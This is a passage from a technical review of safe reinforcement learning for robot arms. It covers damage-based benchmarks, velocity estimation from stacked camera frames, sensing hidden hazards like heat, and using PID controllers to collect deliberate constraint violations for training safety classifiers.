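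Disturbances matter for any controller that works close to a boundary. A hypothetical arm whose tip moves at 0.4 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 4 cm. If the arm picks up a load that raises its inertia by a quarter, the same torque brakes it at only 1.6 m/s², and it needs 5 cm to stop. A policy that learned without the load to start braking 4.5 cm from the forbidden zone would then enter it.

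Human-robot gym (2023) places a simulated person near the robot and includes a shield, a safety filter that protects the person whatever the policy proposes. When the shield works, the number of injuries is a poor measure of what the policy has learned. A better one is how well the policy completes its task while the shield keeps interrupting it.

Kasaura and colleagues, in a benchmark also from 2023, restrict the actions themselves. These limits are easy to check exactly because the simulator can test an action before anything moves. Limiting torque or power protects motors and reduces the force of a collision, but a series of small, permitted torques can still carry the arm's tip into a forbidden region.

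### Damage as a graded quantity

Safety Gym, GUARD, safe-control-gym and ReDMan all express safety as a constraint or cost tied to a particular task. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, object that such costs are abstract, and they propose measuring the physical damage a robot does. Their software gives the robot and every object in a household scene a health value, which starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as damage accumulates.

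For mechanical damage, the software reads the contact forces on each part of an object at every physics step. It separates the force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is typical of impacts, from the remaining force, which is typical of squeezing or pressing. It then calculates:

load = α × (force along the acceleration) + β × (remaining force)

damage = Λ × (load − threshold), or 0 if the load is below the threshold

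The weights α and β allow for objects that survive one kind of force better than the other. A paper cup withstands a fall better than a squeeze. Fragile objects have a low threshold and a high rate Λ. Damage from heat, cold and liquids follows the same pattern. Heat and cold do more damage the further the temperature is outside a tolerated range, and liquids do more damage the more simulated liquid particles touch the object. An object's health is that of its most damaged part, so a cabinet with one ruined drawer counts as ruined.

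Suppose a glass has a damage threshold of 20 newtons and loses 0.6 points of health at each physics step for every newton above it. A gripper pressing on the glass with 15 newtons does no damage, however long it presses. At 30 newtons, the glass loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per step, which would use up its health in 17 steps. A forbidden zone around the glass would count both contacts as the same violation.

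The accompanying benchmark has 32 tasks, 17 in one simulator and 15 in another. Most can be completed either by a quick method that risks damage or by a more careful one. Balaji and colleagues score each task once for completion and once for completion without harm.

The damage signal was first used to select training data. People operated the simulated robot remotely, some with health bars on the screen and some without, and policies learned to imitate the recordings. A policy trained on all the recordings for wiping a countertop completed the task every time, but only 35 per cent of its attempts were safe, meaning every object stayed above 95 points of health. Policies trained on recordings made with health bars, or on recordings with the damaging parts filtered out, were substantially safer across the five tasks.

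They also subtracted damage from the reward in reinforcement learning. In a task of moving a cup of water, further training with this penalty raised safe completion from 20 to 100 per cent. In a task of shelving a cereal box, a different training method raised it only from 13 to 33 per cent. This brings back the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues warned about in 2019, along with the problem of choosing its weight. A graded penalty does at least let the learner distinguish the worse of two bad actions.

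Balaji and colleagues then moved two sets of policies to a real Franka Panda, a commercial robot arm, and ran each set 20 times across two tasks. The policies trained on filtered data completed 75 per cent of the attempts, behaved unsafely in 15 per cent, and completed 65 per cent safely. The policies trained on recordings made without health bars completed 70 per cent, but they behaved unsafely in 75 per cent and completed only one attempt safely. The difference between 3 and 15 unsafe attempts is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few trials. However, the policies received the positions of objects as numbers, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could avoid the same damage using a camera.

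### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the microwave", and outputs movements for a robot. These models learn from large collections of robot data and can attempt many tasks without separate training for each. Developers usually report how often a model completes its tasks.

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a model of this type from the chip company NVIDIA, on eight tasks with no further training. On average, it completed the task in 60 per cent of attempts, but in only 11 per cent without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but safely in only 4 per cent, and turned on a stove in 88 per cent but safely in only 8 per cent. It lit wood in 60 per cent of attempts, but never safely.

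GR00T completed 20 per cent of its attempts to move an object from a counter to a microwave. All of the completed attempts were safe, but the average health of the scene across all attempts was only 29 out of 100. If the safe attempts kept full health, the failed ones must have averaged about 12, so the worst damage happened when the robot never reached the goal. Comparing completion with safe completion would not reveal this damage, so a benchmark of this type also has to report damage across all attempts.

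Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Balaji and colleagues report 30 episodes per task, but every completion rate for GR00T is a multiple of 4 per cent, which fits 25 episodes. The average health for the stove task is given as 0.2192, which is impossible on a scale of 100 if 8 per cent of the attempts caused no damage. It is probably a fraction, equal to about 22 points. "Safe" means no damage in the GR00T tests but a loss of up to 5 points in the imitation tests. The gap between 60 and 11 per cent is too wide for these problems to threaten the main finding, but they make small differences between tasks or models hard to interpret.

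ManiGuard (2026) states its safety requirements in writing. It has 200 base tasks for a Franka arm, each run in five conditions with three random seeds, for a total of 3,000 attempts per policy. If the attempts were independent, a measured violation rate of 10 per cent would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, compared with 6 points for 25 attempts. The extra attempts make it possible to tell two fairly similar policies apart. ForesightSafety-VLA (2026) is another safety benchmark for manipulation.

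### Zones, damage and written rules compared

The table compares the suites that use a numerical cost or a damage score. Safety-Gymnasium has two rows because its mobile robots and hands face different restrictions.

| Suite | Year | Robot | Restriction | Observation | Cost | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 2019 | Point, car, four-legged robot | Areas and objects to avoid | Body sensors and lidar | 0 or 1 by default | Episode continues to 1,000 steps |
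| Safety-Gymnasium, mobile robots | 2023 | The same, plus a racing car, an ant and running robots | Areas, objects, speed | Sensor readings or camera images | Mostly 0 or 1 | Cost keeps accumulating |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hands | 2023 | Two Shadow Hands | Forefinger joint angles | Several hundred numbers | 0 or 1 | Cost at each step out of range |
| GUARD, arms | 2023 | Arms with three or six joints | Fixed or moving spheres | Sensors on the links | Penalty for entering a sphere | Arm passes through and continues |
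| OopsieVerse | 2026 | Household robots | Force, temperature, liquid | Depends on the policy | Graded, with health from 100 to 0 | Designer may end the episode |

The suites can score the same movement differently. If a robot carried an open cup of water over a laptop without spilling any, OopsieVerse would record no damage, because no liquid touched the laptop. Under a written rule such as "do not carry liquids over electronics", the movement would count as a violation, as most people would want. It would also count as one under a geometric zone above the laptop, but so would carrying a dry sponge through the zone, and the designer would have to move the zone whenever someone moved the laptop.

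If the robot crushes the cup in its gripper, well away from the laptop, it violates neither the zone nor the rule about liquids, but a damage score records the harm. Damage scores suit harm that depends on force, temperature or duration, while written rules suit risks that depend on what an object is. Rules can also flag a risky action that causes no harm during the test. This matters because a policy that regularly carries water over laptops will eventually spill some, but a short test may end before it does.

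Both approaches are less exact than a zone. Whether a tip is inside a disc depends only on the tip's position and the disc's centre and radius. The damage to the invented glass depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. With a threshold of 20 newtons, one step at 30 newtons leaves the glass with 94 points, which counts as unsafe in the imitation tests. With a threshold of 25 newtons, the same contact leaves it with 97 points, which counts as safe. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate real damage and that users have to set the parameters for each object by hand.

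The amount of damage also depends on the length of the simulator's physics step, because the damage formula applies at every step and does not account for step length. If a designer halves the step to make the simulation more accurate, a steady one-second squeeze will do twice as much damage unless the designer also halves Λ. Heat and liquid damage are available in only one of the two simulators, because the other does not model temperature or fluids. On the real arm, no health value exists, so Balaji and colleagues judged by eye whether an attempt was safe.

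Two teams could also start from the same written rule and count different numbers of violations. To check automatically whether a robot has moved a liquid over electronics, a team has to write a test on the simulator's state, which means deciding how far to the side of a laptop still counts as over it and whether a closed bottle counts as a liquid. Publishing the test with the rule solves the problem for that benchmark, and the rule then amounts to a set of zones that depend on which objects are present.

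An exact cost does not guarantee reproducible results either. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same navigation task, where a point robot must reach goals among hazards. Their own version finished 10 per cent over the cost limit, and the other two at about twice the limit. The cost was either 0 or 1, so the difference came from the code and its settings.

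## Recovering velocity from stacked frames

Most tasks in these suites give the policy sensor readings, but the policy for the LS3 arm has to judge speed from camera images. Suppose two copies of the arm are in the same pose, with the tip 3 cm from a wide forbidden region. One tip is moving towards the region at 0.4 m/s and the other is moving away at the same speed. If the arms can brake at 2 m/s², the first cannot avoid entering the region, while the second is in no danger. The two images are identical, so a policy that receives only the current image has to treat both arms the same.

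A single frame doesn't show how fast each joint is moving. This is called partial observability, because the observation leaves out part of the state. One frame is enough to judge whether the tip is in the forbidden region now, but predicting whether it will be there a few steps later also requires the joint speeds.

To recover velocity, Wilcox and colleagues supply several consecutive images at once, a technique called frame stacking. They use it only for the torque-driven reacher. In their other tasks, the current position and the action largely determine the next position. The paper does not give the exact number of frames, only "several". That number and the length of a step determine how much time the images cover.

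The training data also had to contain motion. Wilcox and colleagues collected 100 runs of 20 steps from random starting points, drawing each action from a normal distribution centred on the previous action. The torques therefore drifted slowly and kept pushing the same way for several steps, which let the arm gain speed. Independently drawn torques would mostly have cancelled out, leaving the arm to jitter. For an idealised joint with no friction and no torque limit, starting at rest, the typical speed after 20 steps is about 12 times as high with drifting torques as with independent torques drawn with the same variance. Torque limits make the difference smaller on the actual arm.

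LS3 then compresses the images into a latent vector, a list of 32 numbers that a neural network computes from them. The planner's predictions start from this vector, so they can't recover any information about speed that is lost in the compression. The compression network learns to reproduce its input. It has to retain something about the motion to reproduce a stack in which the arm moves, but a slow movement changes only a few pixels along the arm's edges, and leaving out those changes adds little to the network's error.

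### Estimating velocity from two positions

Suppose the tip's position along one direction is x(t) and the frames are h seconds apart. The simplest estimate of its velocity is the finite difference:

v_est = ( x(t) − x(t − h) ) / h

If the true velocity at time t is v and the acceleration a is constant between the frames, the earlier position is x(t − h) = x(t) − vh + ½ah². Substituting this gives:

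v_est = v − ½ah

The estimate is therefore the velocity half an interval ago. If the tip is speeding up towards the zone, the estimate is too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

Errors in the measured positions also make the velocity estimate less accurate. If each position can be wrong by up to e, the difference between two positions can be wrong by up to 2e, and the velocity by up to 2e/h, where h is the time between frames. Putting the frames closer together reduces the lag but increases the effect of position errors on the velocity.

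Suppose a camera shows a workspace 0.5 metres wide across 64 pixels, with 0.02 seconds between frames. Each pixel covers 7.8 mm, so one pixel per frame is about 0.39 metres per second. A tip moving at a steady 0.2 metres per second shifts by about half a pixel per frame. If a program rounds the tip's position to the nearest pixel, its speed estimate jumps between 0 and 0.39 metres per second.

A longer window helps with this. If the program compares the newest frame with one from w seconds earlier, the largest possible error is:

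error = 2e/w + ½aw

The table uses a rounding error of half a pixel and an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Frames in the stack | Window (s) | Rounding error (m/s) | Lag error (m/s) | Largest total error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The total error is smallest when the two errors are equal, at w = 2√(e/a), or about 0.09 seconds here. Five frames are therefore about right for this invented camera, but the velocity estimate is still poor. A tip moving at 0.4 metres per second could appear to move at anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58, so the calculated stopping distance would range from about 1 to 8 cm when the true figure is 4 cm.

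Rounding to whole pixels is a pessimistic assumption. Simulated images usually blend colours along edges, and when a joint turns, pixels change along the whole link. A network can use both cues to locate the arm to within a fraction of a pixel. If the position error were ten times smaller, two frames would limit the velocity error to about 0.06 metres per second, and a longer window would not improve on that. The best number of frames depends on how precisely the network can locate the arm and how quickly the arm can accelerate.

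A third frame also makes it possible to cancel the lag:

v_est = ( 3x(t) − 4x(t − h) + x(t − 2h) ) / 2h

This estimate is exact under constant acceleration, but it doubles the largest rounding error to 4e/h, or 0.78 metres per second for the camera above. The controller's record of the torques it has just applied is a better source of information about acceleration. Classical state estimators such as the Kalman filter combine such a record with a model of the arm and the measured positions.

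Wilcox and colleagues crop images at random during training, which helps the network learn a useful compression. With stacked frames, every image in the stack must be cropped the same way, because shifting one image by a single pixel relative to the next would add a false velocity of 0.39 metres per second in the example.

### Explicit differences work better than plain stacks

A network that receives stacked frames has to learn something like these formulas. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow*, tested how well networks do this. They first trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm on five kinds of input without a camera, using five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. One version used a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

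| Input to the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Positions and velocities (full state) | Learned the best policy quickly |
| Current positions only | Much worse, and often failed completely |
| Last four positions, stacked | Much worse than explicit differences on most tasks |
| Last four positions, through a recurrent network | Worse than explicit differences, and slower to train |
| Current positions and the last three differences | Close to the full state on most tasks |

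The policy given only current positions failed, which confirms that velocity matters for these tasks. The result for stacked positions is more surprising, because four positions contain the same information as one position and three differences, and either set can be calculated from the other by adding or subtracting. The gap in performance must come from how easily the policy learns to use that information during training.

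One plausible reason is that consecutive positions are almost equal. If a joint turns from 1.000 to 1.008 radians between frames, the network must give the two inputs nearly equal and opposite weights before the 0.008 has a noticeable effect on its output. An explicit difference provides that number directly. Shang and colleagues averaged each learning curve over three training runs, which is enough to establish a large gap but not to rank methods that performed similarly.

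They then applied the idea to images in a method called Flare. It computes a latent vector for each image separately, subtracts consecutive vectors, and passes both the vectors and the differences to the policy. They compared it with RAD, which stacks the raw images and shifts them at random during training. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs, after one million steps.

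| Task | Flare | RAD (stacked images) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot walking | 488 ± 221 | 322 ± 229 |
| Pendulum swinging up | 809 ± 31 | 520 ± 321 |
| One-legged robot hopping | 217 ± 59 | 211 ± 27 |
| Finger turning an object | 661 ± 315 | 249 ± 98 |
| Two-legged robot running | 556 ± 93 | 628 ± 39 |

Shang and colleagues report that Flare scored 1.5 times as high on average. That figure is the mean of five ratios, and the finger task's ratio of 2.7 raises it. Flare was no better at hopping and worse at running, and with five runs the difference in walking could be due to chance.

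Further tests on the walking and pendulum tasks support the explanation that the gains come from the differences. When Shang and colleagues kept the separate latent vectors but left out the differences, the method did no better than RAD on the pendulum and much worse on walking. Subtracting raw pixels instead of latent vectors beat RAD but was less stable than Flare. They also tried two, three and five frames. The number of frames had little effect on walking, but two worked best for learning the pendulum task. They suspect that the networks had to learn to ignore irrelevant information in the extra frames.

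These results are fairly reassuring about whether the LS3 arm can reach its goal. Shang and colleagues list the easy reacher task among those where learning from images had already nearly matched learning from the full state. But none of their tasks had a forbidden region. A policy that misjudges the arm's speed on the way to a target can correct the error a few steps later and lose a few points, while the same error 4 cm from a forbidden region can cause a violation.

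### Short windows and longer memories

Frame stacking is still a standard tool. ManiSkill's *mani_skill.utils.wrappers.frame_stack*, a page in the documentation of a simulator for robot manipulation, describes a ready-made component that keeps the most recent observations in a rolling window. Its example stacks four observations of 42 numbers each, so the technique also works on data other than images. It takes little computation and needs no training, but it discards everything older than the window.

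A recurrent network can keep information for longer than a stack of frames can. Many current methods put one inside a world model, a set of networks that predicts how a latent vector changes after each action. In Dreamer, a widely used world model, the encoder combines each new image with the model's prediction from the previous step. If the arm's speed was clear from the images a second ago, the latent vector can still hold an estimate of it, updated for the actions taken since.

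The disadvantage of a recurrent network is that it has to learn what to remember. Shang and colleagues' recurrent version did poorly in 2021, but they gave it only the last four positions, so it could not benefit from a longer memory. Their result shows that a recurrent network is a poor way to calculate velocity from four positions, and is weak evidence about recurrent world models trained on long sequences.

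In *V-MORALS*, Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) used short image sequences to predict whether a robot under a given controller would eventually succeed or fail. They turned each image into a black-and-white silhouette. A network with filters spanning time, height and width then compressed each sequence into two or three numbers, and a second network learned how those numbers change from step to step. To find the long-term outcomes, they divided the space of these numbers into small cells, calculated which cells lead to which others, and followed the links to where the motion settles. The set of starting points that lead to one such place is its region of attraction.

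An earlier method, *MORALS* (2023), did the same from the exact state, so comparing the two shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by using images. Aladin and colleagues report F-scores, which combine the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that the method found; a perfect score is 1. With two latent numbers, balancing a pole on a cart scored 0.81 from the state and 0.29 from images, and a humanoid getting up scored 0.91 and 0.54. With three, the image-based scores rose to 0.81 for the pole and 0.84 for the humanoid, which scored 0.94 from the state. Much of the loss therefore came from compressing the images too far rather than from information missing in them.

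The remaining errors on the humanoid were mostly of the less dangerous kind. With three latent numbers, every start that V-MORALS classified as a success did succeed, but it found only 73 per cent of the successful starts. Noise was a much bigger problem, and the model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.30 when Aladin and colleagues added random noise to the images and retrained it. They blame the network's inability to reproduce noisy images. Velocity estimates are also especially sensitive to noise, because dividing a small position error by a short time step produces a large velocity error. The experiment does not separate these two causes. It also has no single-image version for comparison, so it does not measure how much the sequences helped.

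### Hazards that do not appear in the images

All of these methods assume that recent images contain some trace of the missing information. This is true of velocity, because a moving arm changes position between frames, but it may not be true of other parts of the state.

Suppose the tip passes behind a post 10 cm wide at 0.4 metres per second. It is hidden for 0.25 seconds, but four frames taken 0.02 seconds apart cover only 0.06 seconds. For most of the time the tip is hidden, the stack contains no image of it. A recurrent network can in principle store the tip's last position and speed and predict where it will reappear. If the prediction leaves out an acceleration of 2 m/s², the tip will be about 6 cm from the expected position when it reappears.

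Contact forces are harder to recover. A gripper that presses on a rigid glass with 15 newtons looks the same as one that presses with 30, and since nothing moves, more images add no information. The controller's recent torques would help, because a motor that pushes without moving anything must be pressing against something. A force sensor would measure the load directly.

Temperature can be invisible to an ordinary camera. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied a safety filter that had to prevent overheating in this situation. The filter used Dreamer's latent vector both to predict failures and to choose the backup action that replaces the policy's own.

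In Kim and colleagues' simulated test, a small vehicle drives around a plane with a circular hot plate. It can cross the plate but burns if it stays too long. An infrared image shows the vehicle's temperature at every moment, but the colour image shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left the plate. They trained one filter on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared images, using 4,000 runs with random actions.

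They then placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate. The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time, while the filter with only colour images kept it there, and it burned. In the colour images, damage had only appeared after a vehicle left the plate, so that filter had learned to prevent the damage from becoming visible.

### The wax experiment

The second test used a real Franka arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm could move only up and down, and its ordinary policy held the pan in place, so the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax unsafe when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. They say this corresponds to 77 °C, which seems inconsistent with the 57 to 72 °C range they give for the camera, but the labels depend only on brightness.

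They recorded 180 runs under human control and trained three world models on 140 of them. The first received only colour images, and the second received both colour and infrared. The third received only colour images but had to reconstruct the matching infrared images during training, so it needed no infrared camera once trained. They tested each filter 20 times.

The table also includes F1 scores (the same measure as the F-score above) for predictions 16 steps ahead. The published scores treat "safe" as the positive class. The last column shows the scores recalculated from the published error rates with "unsafe" as the positive class.

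| Images during training | Images in use | Pan lifted | Published F1 | F1 for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | Reliably | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour | 100% | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 attempts. Allowing for the small number of trials, Kim and colleagues estimate that its true success rate is at most 39 per cent. Its published F1 score of 0.90 is a poor guide to this, because about nine in ten of the recorded moments were safe and a model can score well by recognising those. The score drops to 0.50 when it is calculated for unsafe moments instead.

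Most of the colour-only model's errors were false alarms. It wrongly predicted danger in about 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model with both cameras. These false alarms affected what the safety filter learned to do. In one recorded sequence, the robot lifted the pan to safety, but the colour-only model predicted a failure. A backup policy trained on such predictions learns that lifting is dangerous and leaves the pan on the heat.

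The third model is the most informative because it received the same input as the first while it was running. Dreamer's memory gave both models access to past images and actions. The first was never trained to predict temperature, so its training did little to encourage tracking what heats or cools the wax. Training the third model to reconstruct infrared images encouraged this tracking, and the model learned that lifting the pan makes the wax safer.

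It still could not measure how hot the wax was. The filter with an infrared camera usually intervened just before the wax reached the unsafe level, but the third filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often much too early. Intervening too early only wastes time when heating wax, but it might prevent the robot from ever finishing a task that requires heating something to a particular temperature.

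Kim and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem before training a filter. They estimate mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about whether a state is safe. On the wax task, colour images reduced this uncertainty by about 22 per cent and infrared images by about 80 per cent. Classification accuracy, adjusted for the rarity of unsafe states, differed much less, at 87 per cent for colour and 97 per cent for infrared.

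The wax estimate rests on only four test runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The calculation also uses only one image at a time. It gave the third model's encoder a score of 0.15, although that model's filter lifted the pan every time. A low score is therefore a reason to check whether the model's memory supplies what a single image lacks.

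## Feedback controllers that drive the arm into the zone to collect examples

A stack of images can show where the arm is and how fast it is moving, but not which positions are forbidden. LS3 learns that from labelled examples, some of which have to be violations, because a network trained only on safe states could rate every state as safe without making a mistake in training. Quessy and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of real-world reinforcement learning, because the robot should be safe from the start but cannot learn what an unsafe action leads to without trying one.

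Designers do not need such examples if they can write the constraint as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes a method that uses knowledge of the robot's dynamics and constraints to offer the policy only safe actions. LS3 receives images instead of joint angles and has no such formula, so Wilcox and colleagues supplied it with recordings of violations before training began. They made these recordings with a controller designed to enter the red zone.

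### Three sets of recordings

The starting data for the LS3 arm consist of 200 recordings:

| Recordings | Number | How the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 50 | Reaches the goal, though not by the most efficient path |
| Violating | 50 | Starts in a random state, then heads for the zone under a PID controller |
| Random | 100, each 20 steps long | Applies torques that drift from one step to the next |

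If the successful and violating recordings all run for the full 100 steps, they contain 10,000 steps, and the random ones add 2,000.

The random recordings are the runs with drifting torques that the network learns about speed from. The random changes in torque have a variance of 0.2, so a typical change is about 0.45 per step. That is large for a joint whose torque is limited to between −1 and 1, as in the Control Suite version of the arm. MotrixLab's *Two-Joint Robotic Arm Control* lists the same range for the first joint of a similar arm. Without a limit, the torque would typically drift by 1 within five steps, so many of the random recordings probably include stretches at full torque.

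The recordings of violations start in random states so that the arm approaches the zone from many directions. Wilcox and colleagues did something similar in their navigation task, where a point robot starts at a random place, moves in a random direction for 15 steps and then heads straight for the obstacle.

### How a PID controller reaches its target

A PID controller repeatedly measures an error, here the difference between a joint's target angle and its actual angle, and applies a torque that should reduce it. With e for the error and u for the torque, the rule is:

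u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d (de/dt)

The designer chooses the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. The proportional term, K_p e, pushes harder the further the joint is from its target. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing if friction or gravity holds the joint short of the target. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. As the joint approaches its target, the error shrinks, so this term becomes negative and slows the joint.

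The same feedback rule can keep an arm within its limits, and some training methods use it to adjust a Lagrange multiplier. In the recordings that contain violations, the rule steers the arm to a target in the forbidden region.

Suppose a single joint starts at rest, 0.4 radians from the centre of a zone whose edge is 0.15 radians from the centre. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, a torque of 1 accelerates the joint by 5 rad/s², and there is no friction. The table shows the first four steps with invented gains of K_p = 4, K_i = 0.5 and K_d = 0.5.

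| Step | Error (rad) | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Sum | Torque after limit | Speed at end (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.600 | 0.020 | 0 | 1.620 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.500 | 0.039 | −0.125 | 1.414 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 1.200 | 0.054 | −0.375 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.063 | −0.610 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 1.52 |

In the first two steps, the rule calculates a torque larger than the joint can apply. By the fourth step, the derivative term cancels most of the push. But the joint is already moving fast, and it ends the step 0.03 radians from the centre, well inside the zone.

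The gains affect how fast the joint enters the zone. At the end of the fourth step, the joint is moving at 1.88 rad/s with K_d = 0 and at 1.10 rad/s with K_d = 1. Wilcox and colleagues do not give their gains, so a reader cannot tell whether their recordings show fast entries, slow ones or both.

Quessy and colleagues publish the gains for their acceleration-controlled point robot. Their controller works on the robot's velocity instead of its position. For violating runs, where the robot is supposed to hit a block and doesn't need to brake, they use K_p = 5, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0. For the final approach to the goal, where the robot has to stop, they raise K_d to 4. The paper defines the error as the actual velocity minus the desired one, which with positive gains would make a robot that is already too fast speed up further. This is presumably a mistake in the paper, since the controller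 evidently worked.

### What the controller knows and the learner does not

A PID controller needs its error as a number. Wilcox and colleagues do not state where their controller gets this number, but it probably comes from the simulator's record of the joint angles. If they had used the images instead, they would have needed a separate program to locate the arm in each 64-by-64-pixel image.

If the controller does read the true state, it has information that LS3 lacks. This is not a problem for the violating recordings, because LS3 does not learn to imitate them. It needs only the images, the actions and a label for each state, which the simulator can supply.

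On a real robot, the same approach requires measurements that the learner does not receive. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a physical surgical robot to avoid obstacles using only images from an overhead camera. They used the robot's position measurements to check whether it had reached its target, and trained a separate neural network to detect collisions from the robot's current readings and joint positions. Errors in that network would produce wrong labels, a problem that a simulator avoids.

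### Training a network to recognise forbidden states

The main use of the violating recordings is to train a classifier, a network that takes a latent vector and outputs a probability p that the state is forbidden. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −ln p if the state is forbidden, and −ln(1 − p) if it is allowed

If the classifier gives a forbidden state a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. LS3's planner rejects anything with a probability above 0.2, so the classifier can affect planning without being certain.

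Each state needs its own label because every recording of a violation starts with an approach that may be mostly outside the zone. If every step of the approach were labeled forbidden, the classifier would learn to classify much of the workspace as forbidden. Wilcox and colleagues write that they train the classifier on "constraint violating states", which suggests that they label each state separately.

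The recordings of violations also help train the network that compresses the images and the one that predicts the arm's motion, and they provide examples of states outside LS3's safe set. Wilcox and colleagues don't use them to train the network that estimates future reward.

Removing the classifier's check on forbidden states made violations more frequent in the block-pushing task. The same test was not reported for the arm.

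### Entries that the recordings may miss

Fifty violating recordings may not cover every way the arm can enter the zone. Wilcox and colleagues did not vary the number of these recordings or how they made them, so the gaps described here are inferred from how the controller works and have not been measured.

Glancing entries are probably rare in the data, because a controller that aims for the middle of the zone crosses the edge roughly head-on. A policy steering the arm past the zone is more likely to clip it. The correct label is the same in both cases, because it depends only on where the tip is. But the stacked images also give the classifier information about motion, and in its examples the tip is mostly moving towards the centre when it is in a forbidden position. The classifier could therefore underestimate the danger when the tip slides along just inside the edge.

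The recordings may also lack fast entries into the zone. A joint that starts close to the zone has little time to build up speed, and a strong derivative term slows it further. A policy that moves the arm quickly toward the goal could enter the zone faster than in any of the recordings.

Some parts of the edge may have few examples or none. Suppose the zone is a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, so its edge is about 1.26 metres long, and the arm enters at 50 random points. The average gap between neighbouring entries is 2.5 cm, but the largest gap will typically be about 11 cm. If the entries are divided equally among ten ranges of speed, each range has only five, and its largest gap averages 57 cm, almost half the edge. A gap does not always lead to an error, because a network can generalise from nearby examples.

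If the controller always reaches a point with the same elbow bend, the classifier gets no examples of violations with the opposite bend, which looks different in an image.

More images do not necessarily help. If the arm also freezes here when it enters the zone, the 50 recordings show only 50 different entries, no matter how many images they contain.

LS3 can fill some of these gaps later, because it adds new episodes to its data and updates its networks after every ten episodes. The 25 or so zone entries expected during training would join the original 50. The new entries are particularly useful because they come from the policy's own mistakes, but the original violations were collected in advance to avoid such mistakes.

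### More varied violations

Quessy and colleagues tried to get more varied data without writing a controller by hand. They trained a point robot to develop four distinct behaviours, ran each from random starting points and kept the runs that hit the block. All four behaviours produced violations. Training took 4 million steps, and the final set contained 200 recordings, half of them violations.

Quessy and colleagues compared this varied set with one of the same size from handwritten controllers. The robot trained on the handwritten set learned to reach the goal sooner. After 50 further training episodes, the robot trained on the varied set had a larger learned safe set, which they argue makes exploration safer. For this comparison, they report returns and maps of what the networks had learned, but not violation counts. The successful recordings also differed between the two sets, so the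 experiment does not isolate the effect of more varied violations.

### How much violation data is enough

Recovery RL, which switches to a second policy when a safety critic predicts danger, provides more direct evidence. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend using data that violate the constraints in different ways, and they report how many violations their recordings contained. A transition is one step of data, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

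| Task | Transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, first navigation task | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Point robot, second navigation task | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze, from positions | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| The same, with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
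| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

In the navigation and maze tasks, the robot started at random places and drove into the nearest obstacle. In the two lifting tasks, a proportional controller guided the gripper towards the blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues added random noise to its commands near the blocks to make toppling more likely. Even so, fewer than 2 per cent of the transitions in the first lifting task contained a violation.

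They used that task to test how much the recordings mattered. When they skipped training on the recordings, performance was much worse. When they kept this early training but stopped updating the safety critic and the second policy afterwards, performance fell much less. Their score is the ratio of successes to violations since the start of learning, so it favours methods that have information about the constraint early, which is reasonable when every violation does harm.

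Thananjeyan and colleagues also cut the data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and the method still performed well. Its performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained only about 18. This suggests that a few examples can be enough to learn what toppling a block looks like, but they varied the amount of data only on this task. An arm that learns from images may need more.

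A larger share of violations in the safety critic's data does not guarantee good predictions. The surgical robot's data contained a much higher share than the lifting data, but the second policy was not in control during any of the robot's violations, so the critic had missed the danger every time. In the first lifting task, the second policy was already in control in more than 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the weak point in the surgical task. However, it also had to work from images of a real robot, and the experiment does not show which violations, if any, were missing from its data.

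### Deliberate violations on real robots

On a real robot, deliberate violations can break the arm or whatever it hits, so collecting them seems to defeat the purpose of safe learning.

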